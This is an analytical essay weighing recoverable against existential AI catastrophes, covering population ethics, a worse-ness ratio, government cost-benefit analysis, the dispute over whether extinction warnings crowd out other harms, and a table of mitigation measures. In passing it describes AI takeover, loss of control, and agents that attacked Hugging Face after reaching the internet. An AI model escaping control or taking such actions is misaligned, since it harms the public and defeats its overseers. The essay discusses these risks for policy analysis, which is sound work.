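In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion, using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent thought the second step, from 80 per cent dead to extinction, was larger than the first. The share rose to 50 per cent when the question reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when it described a long and extremely good future. It was also higher, at 47 per cent, when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, although a similar test in the United States found no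 clear effect. People apparently think first of the victims, and many answer differently when prompted to think about the future. This explains why they disagree with Parfit but doesn't show who is right.

### An example with 800 million deaths

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance of a recoverable AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people and a 1 per cent chance of one that kills all 8 billion. The expected deaths are

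0.05 × 800 million = 40 million

and

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million.

The extinction risk is therefore twice as bad, even for someone who counts only people alive now.

Let w be how many times worse an existential catastrophe is than a given recoverable one. If we count only present deaths, w is 10 here, because extinction kills ten times as many people. The extinction risk is worse than the recoverable one when 0.01 × w is greater than 0.05, that is, when w is above 5. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) uses a related ratio of the value of avoiding an existential catastrophe to the value of making the current generation better off.

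Counting future generations changes the result enormously. For illustration, Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, or 70 trillion in total. If a life that never happens counts as much as a death, a 1 per cent chance of extinction adds 700 billion lives to the expected loss, and w rises from 10 to about 87,500.

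### Counting everyone who could live

The figure of 87,500 is based on the Total View, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives. Under the same view, if humanity would last only 1,000 more years, the number of future people falls to 70 billion and w to about 98. Two people who share a moral view and agree on the chance of each disaster can therefore still disagree about w because one expects a much shorter future.

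Discounting, which gives later benefits less weight, has an even larger effect. At 3 per cent a year, the 70 trillion future lives count as only about 2.3 billion, and w is 13. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues against using such rates for human survival because they give the distant future almost no weight. Its main calculation uses a rate of zero and values people equally regardless of when they live. That is a defensible moral choice, but a reader who sees only the resulting benefits could easily mistake it for an economic finding.

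A common mistake is to count future people on only one side of the comparison. If the recoverable catastrophe also kept births 10 per cent lower for 200 years, 1.4 billion people would never be born. Counting them, as the Total View does, raises the catastrophe's harm from 800 million lives to 2.2 billion and lowers w from 87,500 to about 31,800.

### Counting only people who exist or will exist anyway

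Many people think that making people happier is good but that creating more happy people is neutral. Greaves and Ord describe two precise versions of this view: presentism, which counts only past and present people, and necessitarianism, which counts only people who will exist regardless of what we choose now. Extinction would prevent all later births, so neither view counts the people who would otherwise have been born after it, and w stays close to 10 in the example on both views.

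Both views also give little weight to a slow recovery. A catastrophe changes who is born, so almost everyone alive a few generations later would not have existed without it. Even if poverty lasts for centuries, the catastrophe has not made these people worse off than they would have been. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. He was sure there must be a moral objection to choices that leave later generations badly off, but he could not find the principle that explains it.

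On these views, w also depends heavily on the type of existential catastrophe. If a bloodless AI takeover left everyone now alive in comfort, a presentist would count only the harm those people suffered from losing their say over the future. That harm may be less bad than 800 million deaths, in which case w is below 1. A value of w calculated for extinction therefore may not apply to other permanent losses.

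Some contractualists, who base morality on principles that no one could reasonably reject, deny that possible people have any claim to be born. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that nothing in contractualism requires this. They draw on Parfit's later argument that coming into existence can be good for someone even if it isn't better for them than never existing. They add that such claims need not be equivalent to those of people who already exist, which leaves room for a middle position where unlived lives count for less than deaths. As an invented example, if an unlived life counted for a thousandth of a death, w would be about 98.

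Extinction might also be especially bad for reasons unrelated to how many people could live. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes the view that humanity is itself valuable and worth conserving, like a great work of art. This view would raise w above 10, though there is no agreed way to determine how far.

Other views lower w. Mogensen cites philosophers who think that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting, or that people harm animals so much that extinction might be desirable. Someone who expects the future to contain more bad than good would subtract the lost future from the harm of extinction instead of adding it. But Greaves points out that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to fear a permanent worldwide tyranny. These people need one w for extinction and another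 for tyranny.

### Giving extra weight to the worst off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This can make a recoverable catastrophe weigh more, because famines and failing hospitals tend to kill poor people first. If all 800 million victims are among the world's poorest, and each of their deaths counts three times as much as anyone else's, the recoverable catastrophe counts as 2.4 billion deaths. Extinction kills the same 800 million people and 7.2 billion others, which counts as 9.6 billion deaths, so w is only 4.

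That is below the break-even value of 5, so the recoverable risk is now worse. But the result also depends on leaving out future people. Greaves and Ord note that a prioritarian can count everyone who could live or only those who will exist regardless of what we do. If 70 trillion future lives counted at the ordinary weight, w would be about 29,000, even with triple weight for the poorest victims.

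The table compares these results for the same 5 per cent and 1 per cent risks.

| Who counts, and how much | w | Extinction risk compared with recoverable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Present people, triple weight for the poorest | 4 | 0.8 times as bad |
| Present people, equally | 10 | 2 times as bad |
| Everyone, discounted at 3 per cent a year | 13 | 2.6 times as bad |
| Everyone, but an unlived life counts as a thousandth of a death | 98 | 20 times as bad |
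| Everyone, equally | 87,500 | 17,500 times as bad |

### Staying uncertain among views

Most people aren't sure which of these views is right. Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and use expected value, weighting each view by the probability that it is right. If people instead acted on whichever view seemed most likely, someone who was 51 per cent confident in presentism would ignore the other 49 per cent.

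In their example, people now alive could give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. For 7 billion people, the sacrifice equals 7 million lives. With 70 trillion future people at stake, the expected gain on the Total View is 700 million lives, or 100 times as much. After subtracting the sacrifice, the net gain on the Total View is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. The safer option is therefore better on balance for anyone who thinks the Total View is at least about 1 per cent as likely as the person-affecting view.

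The same reasoning applied to w gives a striking result. A funder who is 99 per cent confident in presentism and 1 per cent confident in the Total View would use

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 87,500 ≈ 885.

Almost all of that figure comes from a view that the funder thinks is probably wrong. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject the method. The result also depends on how we compare units of value across views. Here we assume that a present person's well-being has the same value under both, which is a natural choice but not the only option. Other methods scale the views to have roughly equal influence, which makes it much harder for an unlikely view to dominate. A funder who finds 885 absurd could instead divide the budget between views in proportion to confidence in them, but would then lose a single ranking of outcomes.

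### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments can spend more on preventing catastrophes without first settling these disputes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying within ten years in one caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

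They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and judge that these would reduce the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
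3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if future generations count for nothing. With less cautious inputs, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

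The argument holds whether or not the catastrophe is permanent, because it values the lives lost the same way in either case. A disaster that killed 5 billion people would leave more than 3 billion alive, who might well rebuild. The calculation also leaves out disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people, so it understates the package's value. For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley show that these smaller disasters are enough to justify the spending. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

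The case is weaker for AI. Around $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for protection against biological threats, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement about the whole package, so it doesn't show how much the AI part would achieve. There are also no past AI disasters to draw on, as there is Covid-19 for pandemics. But the sum for AI is small enough that a modest effect would justify it. At the same cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the risk of a 5-billion-death catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

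According to Shulman and Thornley, cost-benefit analysis and a strong concern for the far future mostly recommend the same first steps, but they differ on two points that matter for recoverable disasters. Cost-benefit analysis gives nuclear war more priority, because a full-scale war is far more likely than one that ends humanity's prospects. It also gives less priority to refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, since these would save few of the people now alive. Governments could still fund refuges if citizens want them for moral reasons, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

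### Same probabilities, different priorities

Two funders who accept the 5 per cent and 1 per cent in the example can therefore reach opposite conclusions. One uses a w of 4 and gives priority to the recoverable catastrophe. The other uses 87,500 and gives it almost no weight. They already agree on the probabilities, so no forecast could settle their disagreement.

Recoverable catastrophes still matter when w is high, but the reason to prevent them changes. Suppose a disaster kills 800 million people and then has a 6 per cent chance of ending in a loss as bad as extinction. The danger of permanent loss adds 0.06 × w times the harm of the deaths. If w is 10, that is 0.6 times, so the deaths are still the larger part. If w is 87,500, it is 5,250 times. A funder who sets w at 10 would want hospital generators and stored food because they save lives. A funder who sets w at 87,500 would care far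 more about whether the people saved were needed for recovery, and might prefer to spend the money on laws that make emergency powers expire.

People's stated priorities may not follow from any w. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American in one survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers first asked half of them the same kind of question about the death of everyone in a city of a million: how likely would it have to be for preventing it to be the highest priority? This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but did not detectably change how people ranked preventing extinction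 against health care, education and other present needs.

Funders can guard against the same inconsistency by writing down w, which they need anyway to divide their budget, before they compare programmes. They should also record who counts, how long they expect humanity to last and what discount rate they use. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, before counting any future ones. If a funder claims to count all future people equally but would not give up a programme that saves 1,000 lives for that cut, then either its stated w is wrong or it is choosing on some other basis.

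## Testing the charge that concern with extinction crowds out other harms

A funder with good reasons for giving extinction great weight could still do harm by campaigning about it, if that drew effort away from other dangers. Critics raised this objection again in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Over the next two weeks or so, several critics replied that such warnings miss the real dangers or make them worse.

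Critics of extinction warnings make three accusations, often in the same article. They say that talk of extinction takes public attention away from other harms, takes money and legislation away from them, and favours remedies that make those harms worse, for instance by giving a few AI companies more power. Any of these accusations could be true while the others are false.

### Which harms the critics mean

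Some critics are concerned with harms other than mass death. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, lists fraud, child sexual abuse images, breaches of copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. These harms are serious, but even if extinction talk crowded out all of them, a funder would learn little about recoverable catastrophes. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also argued that researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems, partly because AI agents were far from matching an ordinary technician at AI research. That reason had become much less convincing by September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors.

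Other critics do fear mass death, but expect people or faulty machines to cause it. In response to that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and to do it much earlier. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, likewise worries more about people using AI to kill one another. Richards and colleagues write mostly about surveillance, disinformation and jobs, but they accept that flawed AI in a nuclear strike system could kill millions. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus imagines someone using AI to manipulate markets, the victims wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating to nuclear war.

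Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) gives the most concrete case, taken from a CNN report. In spring 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials discovered the error and stopped it. Much of the article concerns present harms, such as students letting AI do their thinking, but this incident could have started a war that would count as a recoverable catastrophe.

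### Does extinction talk draw attention away?

Richards and colleagues give the fullest account of how concern with extinction might crowd out other harms. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. A danger as severe as extinction can then push better-documented dangers out of that debate. They also claim that putting extinction first may hinder work on known harms but that "the converse is not true".

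Ball adds that dramatic language can hide who is responsible. News reports described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as having "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Readers who picture a rebellious machine may not ask why the company's security was so poor.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening passages about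 existential risk from AI, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

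| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
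| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only clear effect is an increase in concern. Perceived impact fell in Study 2, though the fall narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. It would be worrying if it had recurred, but it did not in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate more statements.

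The experiments can't settle the whole question, however. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while an editor has to choose which stories fit on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

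A more basic limitation for decisions about recoverable catastrophes is that Hoes and Gilardi treat "catastrophic" and "existential" as the same category. The immediate harms they studied were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so nobody can tell from their results whether news about extinction makes people more or less concerned about an AI-assisted pandemic with survivors. Adding that question to a new experiment would be cheap.

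Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion but is weaker. A review from late 2023 examined the period after extinction warnings became prominent that spring. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly stayed level or increased, and the researchers gained social media followers at least as fast as before. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other subjects showed little clear change, and searches about copyright still increased overall. The reviewer worked in AI governance, closer to the people concerned with extinction than to their critics, and acknowledged that the model probably left out other causes.

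The warnings of 2026 did not displace worries about job losses either. Franzen cites a poll of about 2,300 people dated 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Sixty-four per cent thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80 per cent expected extensive job losses within ten years. Critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions, and one poll can't show how people would have answered without the warnings.

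*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as proof that the distraction claim is false. The finding does refute the simplest version, that hearing about extinction makes a person care less about present harms. The claim that concern with extinction distracts editors and officials remains untested. It would gain support if coverage of AI-assisted pandemics or cyberattacks repeatedly shrank when coverage of extinction grew, after allowing for events that drove the news.

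### Does it draw money away?

Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike. Society spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is unlikely and the money would have to come from more pressing problems, such as climate change. If extinction by AI is similarly unlikely, they argue, making it a global priority would take money from known dangers.

Figures from two funders allow a partial test. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers the largest funder in the field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts 89 grant recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks.

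| Funder and year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Other global catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | Not given |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | Not given |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September | Not given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | About $29 million | About $2.6 million | About $0.16 million |

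At Coefficient Giving, biosecurity funding grew at least fivefold while AI safety funding grew about sixfold. The 2026 figures probably understate biosecurity's share, because they compare biosecurity funding for part of the year with a full-year forecast.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a better example for the critics. About 86 per cent of its money went to AI and less than half a per cent to global catastrophic risks other than AI and biological threats. The analyst who compiled the figures had the impression that earlier rounds gave more prominence to nuclear war and to resilience to disasters of any kind. If so, work on recoverable catastrophes became a lower priority for the fund. But the analyst had not examined the earlier years in the same depth, and some organisations had themselves switched to AI.

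None of these figures separates the risk of AI takeover from other large AI risks. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists funders whose expected spending on AI safety in 2026 adds up to about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. That includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety, and $100 million from Macroscopic, whose priorities include preventing misuse. Counting the whole $1.8 billion as spending on takeover would therefore exaggerate the imbalance. The imbalance may still be large. One rough guess from within effective altruism is that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work to stop people using AI to seize extreme power.

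Funding for work on present harms has grown too. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year. In October 2025, ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*; Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*, 2025). The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

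But a budget can grow and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been. The rate of crowding out is

(what other work would have received − what it did receive) ÷ (extra money for extinction work).

Suppose that without the surge in AI funding, Coefficient Giving would have kept AI safety at $168 million in 2025 and spent $80 million on biosecurity instead of $65 million. The $80 million is invented, and nobody has published a real estimate. In this example, each extra dollar for AI safety displaced about 8 cents of biosecurity funding (15 ÷ 183), even though biosecurity funding more than doubled that year.

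Money may also be the wrong measure of crowding out. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its work. If its most experienced people moved to AI safety, other programmes could lose good judgement and new ideas while their funding stayed the same.

### Does it draw laws away?

Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year. If concern with extinction were crowding out ordinary harms, we would expect legislators to neglect those harms, but American states have mostly focused on them. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 state laws related to AI by late November that year, 65 of which dealt with deepfakes. The most prominent exception to this focus was California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, but California also enacted laws that year on companion chatbots, pricing algorithms and deepfake pornography.

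The pattern continued in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen concerned companion chatbots, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was close to enacting a broad safety law for the most advanced models.

Protection against algorithmic discrimination is the main counterexample. States enacted none of the broad bills on it in 2025, and in 2026 Colorado greatly weakened the law it had passed two years earlier. Federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI are a more likely cause than talk of extinction. Those efforts made exceptions for certain subjects, such as child safety, and Babwah Brennen thinks this may have influenced which laws states passed.

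International meetings give the critics more support. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to the harms the summit left out. An American executive order issued days earlier covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

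Counting laws is a crude test because it gives a narrow rule about deepfakes the same weight as SB 53. A record that could settle the dispute over money and laws would need the following.

- Budgets that use the same categories every year, separating AI takeover, misuse and accidents that could kill a million people, and present harms.
- Plans written before the extinction warnings, and the reasons for rejecting later proposals, to show what funders would otherwise have supported.
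- The hours that grantmakers, legislative committees and regulators spent on each category.
- The reasons bills failed, especially where sponsors dropped one AI bill to make time for another.

The charge would be right if funders cut planned work on pandemics or power grids to pay for research on AI takeover, or if legislators dropped bills on those subjects to make room for rules about superintelligence. It would be wrong if most of the new money came from donors who would otherwise have given nothing to AI or catastrophes. So far, the charge is unproven for funding and looks mostly wrong for American state legislation.

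### Does it favour harmful remedies?

Lazar and colleagues argue that industry leaders who warn of rogue AI have proposed rules that would strengthen their own position. They distrust people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on openly releasing models and training data, which make sense if the aim is to stop an AI from escaping control but could make it harder to inspect AI systems or prevent monopolies.

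Marcus (2026) goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful because investors take them as proof of the technology's power. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry has set the terms of the debate. If so, it may also have too much influence over which solutions people consider.

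Concentrated power matters for recoverable catastrophes as well as for present harms. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on two or three AI suppliers, one fault or successful attack could disable many of them at once. The same few suppliers would also be useful to a government that wanted to monitor or control its citizens.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that critics still need evidence that the investment or corporate influence exists, that extinction talk caused it, and that it hinders work on current harms. The paper explains the rise in investment more simply, suggesting that ChatGPT attracted investors and that their spending then made people more worried about extinction. Marcus gives no figures that would distinguish between the two explanations. One test would be to compare investment after major warnings with investment after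 major product releases.

The remedies adopted so far vary in how well they fit the charge. SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, and the Illinois bill would add yearly outside audits, so neither obviously favors the biggest companies. The White House accord of September 2026 fits the charge better, because it left the companies largely to regulate themselves. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview helped defenders, but it also let one company decide who could use an unusually powerful tool. Openness has risks too, since attackers have misused the open-source program Artex.

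This charge is the most useful of the three to a funder, who can act on it without first measuring public attention or reconstructing old budgets. Before backing a rule, the funder can ask who would gain control over AI, whether outsiders could check how they used it, and whether smaller companies could afford to comply. A bad answer would be a reason to change the rule, but not to stop worrying about extinction.

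### Does broad talk of harm dilute work on extinction?

Some people think Richards and colleagues have the asymmetry backwards, and that attention to present harms crowds out concern with extinction. Almost any problem with AI can count as a "harm", and present harms have victims who can testify, sue and vote. A safety institute with a broad mandate may therefore spend its time on chatbots and deepfakes, and politicians may believe they have dealt with AI safety once they have passed laws about both.

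The legislative record is consistent with this, since states have passed dozens of laws on deepfakes and very few on catastrophic risk. Brookings also notes that policymakers gave existential risk less attention at the 2025 Paris summit than at earlier meetings. The funding record is less consistent with it, because Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has risen quickly. As with the original charge, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

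Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* accepts that talk of extinction can usefully focus attention and funding, but warns that it backfires if it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. Talking about a broader range of harms may also win more support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They conclude that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and checked this by testing messages on 1,063 people. But people who join a campaign because they fear for their jobs may want laws about jobs, and lose interest once those laws pass.

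Both complaints could be partly right about recoverable catastrophes. An engineered pandemic that kills 50 million people is too large and hypothetical to interest legislators who write rules for chatbots, and not permanent enough to be the top priority of a funder focused on extinction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave only a tiny share of its funding to catastrophic risks outside AI and biology, which suggests that both groups could neglect general disaster resilience. But biosecurity funding has grown rapidly at Coefficient Giving, so not every recoverable danger has been neglected.

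## Deciding how to divide effort

Recoverable catastrophes may need a separate programme because the measures that prevent them only partly overlap with those that prevent permanent losses. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Keeping control of a model depends instead on careful training, ways to look inside it, and the developer's willingness to hold it back.

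In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also treat terrorism, rivalry between states and loss of control as separate threats. They propose countering terrorism by tracking AI chips, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and having companies block malicious requests. They expect governments to deter a rival state's reckless bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Such threats might prevent a permanent loss but could also start a war, so a measure against permanent catastrophes can make recoverable ones more likely.

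### Eight measures and what they protect against

| Measure | Effect on recoverable catastrophe | Effect on permanent loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Prevents attacks by misaligned agents, including failed takeovers, but may make AI more useful to people with bad aims | The most direct protection against a takeover | The Hugging Face attack showed the need; nobody can yet test the methods on a superintelligence |
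| Safeguards against misuse | Make AI less helpful to people planning a pandemic or cyberattack | Mostly indirect, through the disasters they prevent | Several developers added them in 2025, but they can't stop misuse of open tools such as Artex |
| Pandemic defence | Saves lives whether or not AI helped to cause the outbreak | Lowers a small risk of extinction or failed recovery | South Korea's reforms after MERS sped up its Covid-19 testing |
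| Cyber defence | Keeps hospitals, power and payments running | Makes it harder for a rogue AI to seize computers, or for anyone to steal a dangerous model | The NCSC judged that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen |
| Backup food and power | Reduce deaths from blackouts, wars and emergency shutdowns | Leave more people to rebuild, and make leaders readier to shut down a rogue AI | Mainly Gruetzemacher's argument |
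| Emergency response plans | Shorten the disaster | May stop a rogue AI before it spreads | RAND's exercises revealed poor preparation but did not test whether plans would work |
| Liability and insurance | Give companies a reason to prevent disasters they could pay for | Very little, since nobody could collect damages after extinction or a takeover | Experience in other industries, with much smaller disasters |
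| Slower AI development | Gives defenders time to repair weaknesses | Gives researchers time to work on alignment | Estimates of the delay, but not of the safety gained |

Cyber defence and response plans are the measures most likely to serve both aims, but they may not be the best use of money, because a measure that helps a little with each aim can still achieve less than a specialised one. Safety work can also create risks. Maharaj warns that research on alignment and oversight can end up making AI more capable, and that bad actors can use the results of safety tests to improve their own systems.

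Liability looks attractive because the people most exposed to AI risks have little power to reduce them. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the public most vulnerable, but held developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, most responsible. Making developers pay for harm would narrow that gap, but only up to the amount they can pay. At Shulman and Thornley's figure of $7 million a life, 1 million deaths would cost $7 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so liability gives it reason to consider only about a seventh of the harm. Compulsory insurance is more promising for incidents near SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

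The evidence on slower development has improved recently. In late November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model of AI progress.

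| Delay | Postpones full automation of AI research by | Postpones automation of nearly all white-collar work by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The same model implies that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an international agreement that includes China. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A funder comparing a slowdown with hospital generators would need to know how much a month of delay reduces the chance of either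 kind of disaster, but neither Lifland nor Amodei has estimated this.

### Two programmes with the same budget

Suppose that a funder can afford only one of two programmes. All the figures below are invented.

| Programme | Cut in existential risk (percentage points) | Cut in recoverable risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A, for example alignment research | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B, for example pandemic and cyber defence | 0.002 | 0.1 |

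As before, w is how many times worse an existential catastrophe is than a recoverable one. If we count a recoverable catastrophe as 1 unit of harm, the value of A is 0.01w + 0.02 and the value of B is 0.002w + 0.1. The two are equal when

0.008w = 0.08,

so w is 10. B is better below that figure and A above it.

If the recoverable catastrophe would kill 800 million people, we can reuse the values of w from the moral views described earlier.

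| w | Value of A | Value of B | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (present people, triple weight for the poorest) | 0.06 | 0.11 | B |
| 10 (present people, equally) | 0.12 | 0.12 | Neither |
| 98 (an unlived life counts as a thousandth of a death) | 1.00 | 0.30 | A |
| 87,500 (everyone, equally) | 875 | 175 | A |

Even with the highest w, A is only five times as good as B, because B also cuts existential risk by a fifth as much as A does. A funder who cares almost entirely about the far future should therefore still choose B if it costs less than a fifth as much as A.

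The least certain input is A's 0.01 points, because nobody can observe such a small change in the chance of an event that has never happened. If A cut existential risk by only 0.006 points, the break-even w would rise from 10 to 20. At 0.003 points it would be 80, and at 0.002 points or less B would be better at any w. A funder whose w is 98 would still choose A at 0.003 points, but only narrowly. For that funder, a better estimate of what alignment research achieves would be more useful than further argument about population ethics.

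### When a separate priority makes sense

A separate priority takes managers' time and divides staff who might work better together. The case for a separate priority is strong when all of the following conditions hold.

1. **The measures differ.** Stored food protects people during a blackout, but an alignment team wouldn't think of buying it.
2. **Different bodies are responsible.** Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who can reduce a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An AI company can change how it trains a model but can't organise a country's food reserves.
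3. **Others neglect the work.** Gruetzemacher finds that the literature on loss of control deals almost entirely with alignment and prevention, and argues that managing an incident after control has failed needs its own planning.

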